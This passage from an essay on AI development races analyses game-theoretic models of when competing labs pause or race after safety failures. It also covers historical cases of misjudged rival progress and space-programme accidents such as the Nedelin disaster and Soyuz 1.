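Those delays are surprisingly long because each firm is certain that the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the strongest form of premise 4 of the rival argument, in which each firm fears that its rival would never stop. If the firms trust each other too little, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, even if both would have been willing to stop.

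More transparency should eventually help rivals stop, but it can make stopping harder at first. Firms can stop together at an agreed time, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. When firms learn of each other's actions sooner, going first becomes more attractive, because a willing rival will follow sooner. But an agreement to stop together also becomes easier to break. Each firm can continue briefly until it confirms that its rival has stopped, and if both do this, neither stops.

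In the same example, suppose the hazard rate is 100% a year and each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival would ever stop. If news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average, stopping together is an equilibrium, although racing is too. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, racing is the only equilibrium. If it takes less than about seven months, a firm can gain by stopping first. Moderately better monitoring would therefore have removed the equilibrium in which both firms stop, without giving either firm a reason to stop first.

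Throughout, the danger ends when development ends. If the technology stays dangerous after both firms have stopped, Fudenberg and Koh find that the proportional gain in profit must fall to a different level before the firms stop:

(the annual increase in the hazard rate)/(r + λ)

Suppose the hazard rate is rising by one percentage point a year and the discount rate is 5%. Firms stop when the gain falls to about 14% a year if the hazard rate is 2%, but continue until it falls to about 7% if the hazard rate is 10%. Firms that already face a high hazard rate have less future profit to protect, so they accept more risk. An accident showing that existing systems had been more dangerous than believed could therefore prolong the race, unless stopping made it possible to repair those systems.

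### Racing, pacing or both

In the second model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), repair is possible. Each firm can choose any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and change it at any time. Safety research moves a threshold forward at a steady speed, g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes the threshold, the hazard may grow with the distance between them, and a pause does not end the hazard until safety research catches up. Pacing here means advancing at speed g.

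As before, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β. If both pace, their profits grow at g(α − β). Suppose they start level at the safety threshold, each earning 1 a year, and face a constant hazard rate λ if they go beyond it. Racing forever is worth 1/(r + λ − (α − β)) to each firm, and pacing forever is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)). Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

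λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth that the firms give up by pacing. If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.10 a year, it comes to 5% a year. When the hazard grows with distance, the firms compare this figure with the effective hazard, which is the constant rate that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the growing hazard does.

Below that cutoff, pacing cannot last, because either firm could start racing and do at least as well as if both raced, whatever its rival did. Above the cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium, but racing may be one too, because a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up (1 − g)α of profit growth, more than it would if both slowed. The results below use α = 0.15 and β = 0.05.

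| Effective hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Racing, but not lasting pacing |
| From 5% to 7.5% | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 7.5% | Pacing, but not a strategy of always racing |

A failure that raised both firms' estimate of the effective hazard from 4% to 6% would therefore make pacing possible, but the firms could still get stuck racing. Faster safety research would also help. If g were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the lower cutoff would fall from 5% to 2%, because the firms would give up less by keeping to the safe speed.

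A hazard below the cutoff can still be large by ordinary standards. At 4% a year, the chance of disaster over ten years is about one in three. The firms race anyway because they count only their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted society's losses.

Low hazard also doesn't quite guarantee endless racing. If firms can respond to each other's past behaviour, the proof that racing is the only outcome at low hazard holds only if they discount the future heavily. In this example, at a hazard of 4%, the discount rate must be above 21% a year. At lower rates, the firms might still manage some more complicated form of restraint, though not permanent pacing.

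Secrecy matters most when the hazard is only just high enough for pacing. Suppose each firm paces until it sees that the other has sped up, and then races. With a 12% discount rate and an effective hazard of 6%, the formulas imply that pacing can hold even if a rival's progress stays hidden for nearly seven years. At 5.1%, it can hold for only about seven months of hidden progress, because a longer secret lead would be worth more than the safety the firms give up.

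### One developer's restraint and a rule for everyone

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares a race between three AI labs with a rule that binds all of them. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use to make AI more capable. The race runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake.

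In the main scenario, the racing labs take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months, and the chance falls to about 6%. The inputs are judgments about a scenario, not estimates. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the competition so that racing labs would choose that speed. The model produces only the 69 months. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25%, a common rule would lower it by 21 percentage points, compared with 69 points in the main scenario.

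Gan explains the difference by comparing the reductions in danger that a lab would demand in return for a month's delay. Danger here means cumulative hazard, the hazard rate added up over the whole race. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough, because every lab is delayed and none falls behind. A racing lab demands about 8.3 points. Of the gap between the two figures, 0.5 points arise because the racing lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, and another 7.5 come from the risk of losing the prize.

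If only one lab adopts the slow pace, its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would bring. Slowing down alone does more good here than in Polborn's model because each lab creates some of the danger and removes part of it by slowing. But the lab that slows gives up much of its chance at the prize, and each of the three labs would have the same reason to break a voluntary pledge. For that reason, Gan expects no slowing from the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed.

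Adding labs makes the race faster. It takes about 28 months with two labs and less than 15 with four, because each additional lab leaves the others responsible for a smaller share of the total danger and gives them another competitor for the prize. Polborn finds the opposite, in a model where one reckless player can expose everyone to the full danger, however many others there are.

Gan's most surprising result is that if every lab published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. Actual publication falls well short of this because it is late and incomplete, and it also helps foreign rivals.

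### Does the race defeat its own purpose?

A race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose if Katzke and Futerman are right that the winner's AI would endanger the winner too. Roussel and colleagues examine a similar idea in a model where two states each choose to pause or race. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of experts. A safe victory is worth 1, and a catastrophe brings a loss, C, that can be much greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, assume that a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's success.

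When C is low, both states race, especially if they are close together. At a higher C, each prefers a joint pause but needs to trust the other to keep it, and at a very high C both pause. If one state is well ahead, then for some values of C it pauses while the other races, hoping to overtake. Roussel and colleagues concede that there currently seems to be limited room for a moratorium, though they expect that room to grow as people take the danger more seriously.

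A simplified calculation shows why even a very large C may not be enough. Suppose two states are evenly matched, coming second is worth nothing, and only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. A state that races while its rival pauses is sure to win, but with a 15% risk of catastrophe, so racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15C. Once C exceeds about 2.3, racing against a paused rival is worth less than pausing, and a joint pause becomes an equilibrium.

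But if the rival is racing anyway, the 15% risk remains whichever state wins. Racing is then worth 0.425 − 0.15C and pausing −0.15C, so racing is better however bad the catastrophe would be. A high enough C turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but a lone pause is still worthwhile only if it makes a catastrophe less likely. A lone pause could do that if each racer adds its own danger, as in Gan's model, or if the developer that pauses is the one at the frontier.

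When the hazard is low, below the lower cutoff in Fudenberg and Koh's second model, both firms would rather race together than pace together. Better monitoring or more trust wouldn't change that preference. Outsiders would still benefit from a slower pace, but someone other than the firms would have to impose it.

So the disagreement depends first on whether the hazard is large compared with what developers gain from speed, and then on whether one developer's pause would reduce the hazard. As with the break-even value, estimates of the hazard are too rough to settle the first question in close cases. Most of these models also assume that rivals reason correctly and know how close they are to each other. A developer that continues after a failure because it still considers the hazard low needs to explain why the failure hasn't changed its estimate. If it admits that the hazard is high but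 says that its rival would not pause too, it is describing a problem of trust and detection, and continuing gives the rival no more reason to trust it.

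## Has the rival been as close as was feared?

Premise 2 of the rival argument is that the rival is close enough for a pause to matter. Unlike the rivals in most race models, real developers usually have to estimate how close the other side is from limited evidence about a secret programme. Historians can now check such estimates for several contests of the last century. These cases are famous partly because the estimates were wrong, so they show how estimates fail but not how often.

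### The German atomic bomb

In June 1942, Arthur Compton warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the first American bombs would be ready. Wellerstein (2015) points out in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* that Compton had no access to intelligence about German work and assumed that German physicists were as capable as American ones. Compton also wanted the American project to move faster, and the warning helped his case. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, many people thought that Germany might have a two-year lead.

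The Germans knew roughly what the Americans knew but drew a different conclusion. Just as American leaders were moving from research to production, German leaders decided that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. Germany kept only a modest research programme on reactors.

By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. It could easily follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist, and it saw no sign of industrial-scale work. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while reports that Germany had enough raw material remained unexplained. By June, the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, was talking to congressmen about the race with Germany in the past tense.

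Better evidence came from the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers who followed the Allied armies into Europe. According to HistoryNet, its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found a trove of papers in Strasbourg in November 1944 that included correspondence with Heisenberg. Goudsmit concluded from documents, laboratories, interviews and tests of river water that Germany had no bomb and "was not likely to have one in a reasonable time". Groves seems to have kept some doubts until the Allies had seized Germany's nuclear materials and scientists the following spring.

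The news hardly affected the American project. Wellerstein names the physicist Joseph Rotblat as the only scientist to leave Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, once it was clear there was no race. The others carried on, and Japan became the target.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957, and in February 1959 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that it was mass-producing them. CIA analysts believed him. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a once-secret CIA history, compares the forecasts that American intelligence agencies issued in February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviets turned out to have.

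| Date | Actual launchers | Agencies' joint forecast | Air Force's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

There were already reasons for doubt. By April 1960, a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed none outside the Soviet test range. American spy planes had not photographed much of the Soviet Union, which might explain the missing sites. But Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, calculated that building a force of the expected size would take up to 500,000 construction workers, and the lack of any sign of them was harder to explain. The Air Force concluded that the other agencies were missing the evidence. That August, it raised its forecast for mid-1963 to 700 launchers, while the Army and Navy expected 200.

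The dispute ended when satellites began to photograph the launch sites. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, had also reported that the missile gap was a hoax. In September 1961, the CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. Soviet leaders had probably decided to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better model. The new forecast for mid-1963 was 75 to 125 launchers, which proved correct, although the Air Force still predicted 250.

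The same document confirmed that the Soviets had about 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most within range of Europe. The agencies had been roughly right about that threat all along.

The United States kept building missiles, going from 40 ICBMs in 1961 to more than 1,000 by 1965, according to Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). The missile gap that had made the build-up seem so urgent never existed, though the build-up may still have been partly a response to the Soviet force, which was also growing by then.

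### The Soviet Moon landing

When President John F. Kennedy committed the United States to a Moon landing in May 1961, he had no evidence that the Soviets were planning one. The Space Review's *The Moon in the crosshairs* recounts that a month earlier American intelligence had guessed the Soviets could land in about 1969 at the earliest, although they had no landing programme. The Soviet leadership secretly approved a crewed landing only in August 1964, having concluded in late 1963 that the Americans were serious, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. NASA had spent three years competing against a Soviet programme that did not yet exist, and its own progress helped persuade the Soviets to start one.

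In the summer of 1963, the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, Mstislav Keldysh, told a visiting British astronomer that his country had rejected a crewed Moon landing for the time being. This was true, and when the press reported it, some journalists complained that NASA was racing itself. In April, the CIA board that approved major estimates had admitted having no evidence of a Soviet landing programme, but it still thought the chances of one were better than even.

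Sayre Stevens, a CIA analyst, drafted reports in 1963 and 1964 that cast doubt on whether there was a race, and his superiors published neither. Stevens suspected that Albert Wheelon, a senior CIA official, was protecting Apollo, because NASA's head, James Webb, had been telling people there was evidence of a race. Wheelon later said that he would not have hesitated to undercut Webb and had only wanted to be sure, since the estimate would affect national policy. Stevens conceded that his evidence was too weak to settle the matter. The Soviet decision in August 1964 would soon have made his second report out of date anyway.

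American estimates improved once there was a real programme to observe. The Space Review reports that by about 1967 analysts had concluded that the Soviet programme, based on the huge N1 rocket, could not compete with Apollo. NASA did not slow down. It still had Kennedy's deadline to meet, and the Soviet Zond programme could still beat it to the lesser goal of a flight around the Moon. In July 1969, an N1 exploded just after lift-off, which American photo-interpreters noticed a month later, after Apollo 11 had landed.

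### Surprises in the other direction

These cases don't justify discounting every alarm, because the Soviet atomic bomb came sooner than the CIA expected. In October 1946, the agency predicted that the Soviets would have their first bomb between 1950 and 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) shows that its forecasts then became more precise but less accurate. By July 1948, analysts thought mid-1953 was the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible. They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviets tested a bomb.

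Despite evidence to the contrary, the analysts had relied on pre-war geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had little good uranium ore. In 1947, a source at a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that the plant was shipping out 30 tons of distilled calcium a month, when the United States produced only three to five tons of calcium a year. Calcium that pure, in that quantity, could only be for making uranium metal, and there was enough to make as much as 60 tons of metal a month. The analysts also based their timetable on the American project, although the Soviets had help from spies and German scientists and knew that a bomb could work.

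Burr (2009), introducing a collection of declassified documents, describes how the Soviet test came to light within weeks. An American aircraft picked up radioactive traces on 3 September, and President Harry Truman announced the test on the 23rd. The CIA's director told Congress that his agency had been wrong by only "a few months", which was true of the earliest date it had thought possible but not of the date it had thought most probable. This time policy did change, as the test helped prompt NSC 68, a government report of April 1950 that called for massive military spending. The Soviets had kept their project secret partly to avoid provoking such a response.

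The launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957 shocked the American public but not the government. Ryan and Keeley (2017), in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, show that intelligence agencies had estimated in December 1955 that the Soviets could launch a satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 that they could do so that year. The article appeared in the CIA's own journal, which could be expected to defend the agency, but the dated estimates support its account. The agencies did not know the day of the launch, and they had estimated only what the Soviets were able to do, without predicting that they would do it.

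President Dwight Eisenhower had knowingly risked coming second when he chose a more scientifically ambitious satellite project over an Army proposal that promised to be ready a year earlier. He did so partly to keep the satellite separate from military missiles. His adviser Nelson Rockefeller had warned him that, with so much prestige at stake, this was "a race that we cannot afford to lose". So Eisenhower underestimated the prestige at stake, not how close the rival was. After Sputnik he gave the satellite project higher priority.

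The shock may also have contributed to the next overestimate. After the surprises of 1949 and 1957, few officials would have wanted to miss another Soviet advance. In December 1957, the agencies judged that the Soviet ICBM programme had extremely high priority and might already be a crash effort.

### Why the errors run both ways

Secrecy makes estimates of a rival's progress less accurate, but not consistently too high or too low. Stalin hid a project that was further along than the Americans thought, while Khrushchev boasted of a missile force that barely existed. American analysts filled the gaps in their knowledge with their own country's experience. Compton thought a German bomb was near because an American one was feasible. The CIA thought a Soviet bomb was distant because the Soviets seemed to lack the ore the Americans had used. Stevens later said that he had probably looked too hard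 for a Soviet programme that resembled NASA's.

Worst-case planning raises estimates of a rival's progress. Groves considered a German bomb so unacceptable that he treated it as real until someone could rule it out. Assuming the worst is a sensible way to decide how many air-raid shelters to build. It is not the cautious choice when deciding whether to continue development after a safety failure, because it justifies taking more risks with one's own technology.

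Budget interests can also influence estimates of a rival's strength. The joint missile estimate of August 1960 carried 36 dissenting footnotes, which Parkinson and Potter say supported the short-term interests of the individual services. The Air Force, whose budget had most to gain from a large Soviet missile force, gave the highest forecast. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, gave the lowest and came closest to the truth, although even their forecast was more than twice the actual number. An estimate that serves its author's interests is therefore not necessarily wrong.

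### Can the truth make a race more dangerous?

It seems obvious that rivals would be safer if they knew the truth about each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this depends on how close they are and how much luck is involved. They start from Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a state's performance, k, is its capability minus its spending on safety, but the better performer no longer always wins. State i beats state j with probability

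e^(m·k_i) / ( e^(m·k_i) + e^(m·k_j) )

Here m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how much a lead in performance affects the chance of winning. If m is 0, each side has a 50% chance whatever the lead. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning when m is 1 and a 92% chance when m is 5.

As in the earlier model, a race in which neither state knows even its own capability is never more dangerous than one in which each knows only its own. Making both capabilities public can either reduce or increase the danger. If the states are far apart, they compete less, because the laggard has little hope of winning and the leader can be careful and still expect to win. If they are close, both take fewer precautions, because each sees that a little less safety could decide the race. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the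 enmity between the states, up to a maximum of 1. When enmity is 0.9, a leader that is 0.9 ahead takes full precautions. With a lead of 0.45, its victory has a 50% chance of ending in disaster, and with a lead of 0.09, a 90% chance.

When luck matters more, developers gain less by cutting corners, so even close rivals are more careful. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main numerical example, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. They infer that openness helps most early in a race, when nobody is sure what will work, and that secrecy may be safer near the end. After an accident, a developer might therefore do best to publish the cause without revealing how close it is to finishing.

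The historical support for the model is weaker than the mathematics. Emery-Xu and colleagues present the missile gap as a case where secrecy made a race more dangerous, because the Americans thought they were behind, and suggest that the Soviets might have prevented this by proving how few missiles they had. That is plausible, but the main result was more missiles rather than less careful engineering. The Americans also acted on a false belief about their position, whereas a state in the model can lack information but never has false information. Emery-Xu and colleagues also treat Sputnik as a case where the United States underestimated Soviet progress, which is hard to reconcile with the estimates that Ryan and Keeley describe.

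### Deciding with a poor estimate

After a failure, a developer can work out how sure it needs to be that its rival is close to justify continuing. In the earlier break-even example, pausing lowered the developer's chance of arriving first from 70% to 50%. Suppose this drop applies if the rival is close, but the rival may be so far behind that the developer would win even if it paused. Suppose also that the developer considers the rival's victory as bad as a disaster, the assumption most favourable to continuing.

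| Situation | Danger if it presses on | Danger if it pauses | How sure it must be that the rival is close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | 20% | 5% | 64% |
| After a failure, if some of the new danger would survive a pause | 30% | 15% | 70% |
| After a failure, if a pause repairs the fault | 30% | 5% | 94% |

A developer that saw any value in the rival winning safely would need to be more than 94% confident, and few of the estimates described above deserved even that much confidence.

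Finding no sign of a close rival is also evidence that the rival isn't close, and the more thorough the search, the stronger the evidence. Suppose a developer thinks there is an even chance that its rival is close, and a search finds nothing. The probability falls to about 17% if the search had an 80% chance of detecting a close rival, but only to about 44% if it had a 20% chance. Groves demanded that every worrying report be explained away, which the evidence could hardly do before Germany's defeat. A developer can avoid this problem by deciding beforehand what evidence would change its mind.

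The opposite mistake is to plan a long pause because of a lead that doesn't exist. To avoid it, improving detection may be easier than improving forecasts. American officials began organising a system to detect foreign nuclear tests in 1947, when their analysts thought a Soviet bomb was years away, and it was working by the spring of 1949. The analysts' forecast was wrong by almost four years, but the system allowed officials to learn of the Soviet test within a few weeks. However, it could only detect a bomb the Soviets already had, which would be too late in a race where the first to finish wins everything. A developer that pauses also needs earlier signs to watch for and a date on which to reconsider.

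A developer should also ask what it would do if its rival turned out to be far behind. Albert Einstein had been among those most worried about a German bomb. After the war, as Emery-Xu and colleagues recall, he said that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known the Germans would fail. Most of the Manhattan Project's scientists learned of the German failure before the bomb was finished, and they stayed. A developer that would continue no matter how far behind its rival was, whether in wartime Germany or in China's AI industry today, needs a justification other than the race.

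## What happened when space programmes paused or pressed on?

The United States and the Soviet Union both had serious accidents during the space race, and each sometimes paused and sometimes pressed on. Historians now know what both sides were doing at the time, so they can compare each decision with the rival's actual position. They can also see how long the pauses lasted and what developers gained or lost by them. But they can't know what would have happened if either side had chosen differently, and a reckless launch may succeed by luck.

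### The R-16 explosion

In October 1960, Soviet engineers were preparing the first launch of the R-16, an intercontinental missile meant as an answer to the American Atlas, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* (2010). The Soviets had reason to want it because they had only four launchers for such missiles, though Khrushchev implied they had more. But the launch date was set for a different reason. RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* reports that Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the head of the Soviet missile forces, and Mikhail Yangel, the missile's designer, wanted a success to present to Khrushchev on 7 November, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution.

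The problems began on 23 October, around the time crews finished filling the missile with toxic, self-igniting propellant. Fuel leaked, a faulty control panel burst the wrong seals, valves on one engine fired by themselves, and a power distributor failed. Without those seals, the missile could stand fuelled for two days at most. The crews had no procedure for draining it, and draining would have made it useless for another attempt. General Konstantin Gerchik, who commanded the test range, later claimed that his team had proposed draining it anyway and was refused.

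Nedelin's commission had crews repair the fuelled missile instead, according to NASA's *Challenge to Apollo*, a history of the Soviet space programme. The next evening, half an hour before the planned launch, some 200 people were still near the pad, and Nedelin had been sitting within 20 metres of the missile. Someone reset a switch that technicians had left in the wrong position after a test. This ignited the second-stage engine, which burned through the fuel tank beneath it. Yangel survived because he had left to smoke a cigarette. RussianSpaceWeb puts the deaths at 92, based on an official list and later additions, while the NASA history gives 126 and mentions estimates as high as 165.

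Investigators blamed the explosion on a design flaw that let the switch open the engine's valve, and concluded that resetting the switch before connecting the missile's batteries would have prevented the fire. The leak and the burst seals did not themselves cause the explosion, but pressing on after them made crews more likely to miss such a step, because they were doing several jobs at once against a two-day limit. It also put far more people near the missile than the launch required. In *The Russian R-16 Nedelin Disaster* (2015), Abiin, Maricle-Fitzpatrick and colleagues suggest that the main cause was a wider flaw in safety management, rooted in cultural and political values.

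The rush didn't save time. Investigators wanted to resume testing in November, but according to RussianSpaceWeb, the second missile didn't reach the range until 1 January 1961. It flew on 2 February, more than three months after the first was lost. Draining the first missile would have meant losing it and missing the holiday date, but pressing on had the same results and also killed many of the people who knew how to launch it.

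The explosion also delayed the Soviet effort to put a man in space. Earlier that October, the Soviet leadership had approved a crewed flight for December, in time to beat NASA's Project Mercury. Many of the same organisations worked on both the missile and the Vostok spacecraft, and according to NASA's history, more than two weeks passed before active work on Vostok resumed. By then, the earliest the Soviets could hope to launch a man was late February 1961. NASA was aiming for early spring, so the missile accident had left the Soviets with only a slim lead.

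### The extra Mercury test

On 31 January 1961, NASA launched a chimpanzee named Ham on a Redstone rocket, intending this to be the final test before an astronaut flew. *MR-2*, a chapter of NASA's history of Mercury, describes several failures during the flight. The engine produced too much thrust and used up its oxygen early, which triggered the escape rocket. Ham's capsule reached 5,857 miles per hour instead of the planned 4,400 and landed 422 miles away instead of 290. A valve shook open and the cabin lost pressure, but Ham's sealed couch protected him. When helicopters arrived, the capsule was on its side and taking on water, though Ham was well enough to accept an apple after his rescue.

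Engineers disagreed about what Ham's flight meant. The Space Task Group, the NASA team in charge of Mercury, took his survival as a sign that an astronaut could come through even a bad flight. Wernher von Braun's team, which was responsible for the rocket, was less satisfied, because the previous Redstone had also gone too fast. American Spacecraft, a site that carries more of the same history, reports that the team identified seven major component problems, five minor ones and six procedural difficulties. The engineers doubted that either flight would have endangered a passenger, and their studies put the chance of a successful launch at 88% and of crew survival at 98%. But NASA had a rule that nobody would fly until every responsible party was satisfied, and Kurt Debus, who ran the launches, wanted at least one uncrewed flight without a major fault. In late February, NASA's leaders agreed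 to add an uncrewed flight.

The Soviets did not look like an immediate threat when NASA made this decision. As far as the Americans knew, two of the three Soviet test spacecraft had failed. Then, on 9 March, the Soviets recovered a dog from orbit.

NASA made seven changes to the Redstone and launched the extra test on 24 March. The rocket exceeded its planned speed by 89 feet per second, compared with more than 1,000 in January. The next day, the Soviets announced that they had recovered another dog. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth on 12 April, and Alan Shepard made his 15-minute flight on 5 May.

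According to NASA's *Mercury-Redstone Launch Vehicle*, the delay allowed the Soviet Union to capture the headlines. If Shepard had flown on 24 March, he would have beaten Gagarin by 19 days. But American Spacecraft's *Suborbital Flights into Space* puts the earliest date his assigned capsule could have flown at 2 May, after a series of repairs that included work on its control system and the replacement of corroded pipes. No other capsule was fit to carry a person. In that case, Shepard would have flown after Gagarin even without the extra test. Technicians might have finished sooner if the rocket had been waiting for them, but some of the repairs had started to delay the flight before NASA added the test.

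A March flight faced political obstacles too. Some of the president's scientific advisers had medical doubts about sending a man into space, and Gagarin's safe return seems to have removed those doubts. According to the same history, NASA could not have gone ahead with Shepard's flight immediately if Gagarin had not flown when he did. A March flight would also have been a smaller first than Gagarin's, because Shepard's rocket could only send him up and back down, not into orbit.

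The Soviets had also made their crewed flight wait for tests. A spacecraft carrying two dogs self-destructed during re-entry on 2 December 1960, and another failed to reach orbit on 22 December. In January, the commission in charge of Vostok decided to fly the version built for a cosmonaut twice without a crew, and to approve a crewed flight only if both flights succeeded. These were the two flights that brought dogs back in March. NASA therefore lost to a rival that had held itself to a similar standard, so this is a poor example of caution losing to recklessness.

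NASA took more risks when nobody was on board. After an Atlas rocket carrying a Mercury capsule exploded in July 1960, engineers strengthened the next rocket with a steel band. The Air Force worried about another public failure, but NASA agreed to take all the blame if the launch failed and went ahead on 21 February 1961. The flight succeeded and gave the engineers evidence they could not have got by waiting. A developer can therefore continue testing while delaying the step that puts lives at risk.

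### Two accidents in one race

After the Apollo fire of January 1967, NASA flew no crew for more than 20 months, until 11 October 1968, but it continued to test rockets and spacecraft.

Engineers replaced the capsule's two-part hatch, which took at least 90 seconds to open, with a single hatch that opened in seconds. According to American Spacecraft's *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport*, the astronauts had already asked for a new hatch, mostly to make spacewalks easier, and NASA had planned to fit it to later spacecraft. The engineers also removed flammable materials, protected the wiring and plumbing, and stopped filling the cabin with pure oxygen on the launch pad. Apollo Explorer describes similar changes to the lunar module, the craft that would land on the Moon. Its builder, Grumman, replaced nylon cloth with non-flammable glass fibre. Together, the changes added three or four months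 to delivery times.

George Mueller, NASA's head of crewed spaceflight, later told Congress that the fire had delayed the first crewed Apollo flight by 18 months, but that other parts of the programme had advanced during the delay. The lunar module, the Saturn V rocket, the computers and the flight simulators all had time to catch up, which helps explain why the landing slipped by much less than the first crewed flight. According to Apollo Explorer, NASA's schedules in December 1966 showed the first definite lunar mission in November 1968. Apollo 11 landed eight months later, in July 1969. The fire can't account for all of those eight months, because the lunar module was already late.

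When NASA stopped, it could not have known that its rival would soon stop too. In early 1967, the Soviets were preparing to launch Soyuz 1, the first crewed flight of a new spacecraft, although all three uncrewed flights had run into serious trouble. The third had come back with a hole burned in its heat shield. NASA's *Challenge to Apollo* recounts that most of the engineers whom the chief designer, Vasily Mishin, consulted still favoured sending a crew. One department head, Ivan Prudnikov, objected that the improved heat shield needed more testing.

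The rival argument was unusually weak then, because the Americans were grounded. But no cosmonaut had flown for two years, and American crews had flown ten Gemini missions in that time. Soviet leaders also wanted a success near the May Day holiday. General Nikolai Kamanin, who oversaw the cosmonauts, told a radio interviewer in March that the Soviets would fly only when they were sure of success, and implied that haste had killed the Apollo crew. A week before the launch, he wrote in his journal that he was not fully confident in the flight but saw no sufficient reason to object.

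Vladimir Komarov was to go up alone in Soyuz 1. Three more cosmonauts would follow a day later in Soyuz 2, and two of them would cross over to his ship in a spacewalk. As soon as Komarov reached orbit, one of his solar panels jammed and a sensor he needed for steering failed. Several members of the commission wanted to call off Soyuz 2 and bring him home, but Mishin hoped to save the mission, and the commission waited most of a day before cancelling the second launch. The disappointed Soyuz 2 crew accused the commission of too much caution. Komarov left orbit using a manoeuvre no cosmonaut had practised. Then his main parachute stuck in its container, the reserve failed to fill with air, and he died when the capsule hit the ground.

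Soyuz 2 had the same parachute defect. The Space Review concludes that if the second launch had gone ahead, all four cosmonauts would almost certainly have died. The commission had cancelled the launch because of the solar panel and steering problems, and did not know about the defect. A pause can therefore protect people from faults that nobody has found yet, a benefit that developers can easily miss if they consider only the known fault.

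Another uncrewed flight, with a ship prepared in the same way, would probably have revealed the problem without killing anyone. Four drop tests had not revealed it, perhaps because only these two ships had the fault. The official inquiry blamed air pressure for jamming the parachute. A later explanation, which the NASA history calls more likely, is that technicians baked a protective coating onto the ships without covering the parachute containers, which left the inside walls rough.

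The accident halted all three main Soviet crewed space projects, including the two aimed at the Moon. Engineers made the parachute container larger and conical, polished its inside walls, and had technicians photograph the packing of each parachute. Uncrewed flights continued, and in October 1967 two Soyuz ships docked automatically. The next cosmonaut flew on 26 October 1968. Astronautix's *Soyuz 1* estimates that the disaster set the Soviet lunar programme back by 18 months. In January 1969, the crews of Soyuz 4 and Soyuz 5 carried out the transfer planned for Komarov's mission.

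American and Soviet crews thus returned to space within about two weeks of each other, and neither country's pause let the other pull far ahead. This joint pause was the kind that would solve a stag hunt, but it resulted from two accidents rather than from agreement or trust. If Komarov had landed safely, the Soviets could have spent the next 17 months flying crews while the Americans flew none, a risk NASA had accepted in January.

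### Opposite choices in late 1968

The Saturn V, the rocket built to take Americans to the Moon, flew well on its first test in November 1967 but badly on its second, the uncrewed Apollo 6 mission of April 1968. The first stage shook lengthwise, a problem engineers call pogo. Two of the second stage's five engines shut down early, and the third stage's engine failed to restart in orbit. By the standard Debus had applied to the Redstone in 1961, the next flight should also have been uncrewed.

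NASA decided that it could rely on ground tests instead, because its engineers had found the causes. They reduced the shaking by trapping helium in the valves of the first stage's oxygen lines, where the gas acted as a cushion. One second-stage engine had shut down because the fuel line to its igniter broke, and crossed wires had then switched off a healthy engine. Earlier ground tests had missed the weakness in the fuel line because the cold pipe turned the air around it to liquid, which damped the vibration. In a vacuum there was no air to do this, and the flexible part of the pipe vibrated until it broke. The engineers replaced it with a stiffer design and corrected the wiring.

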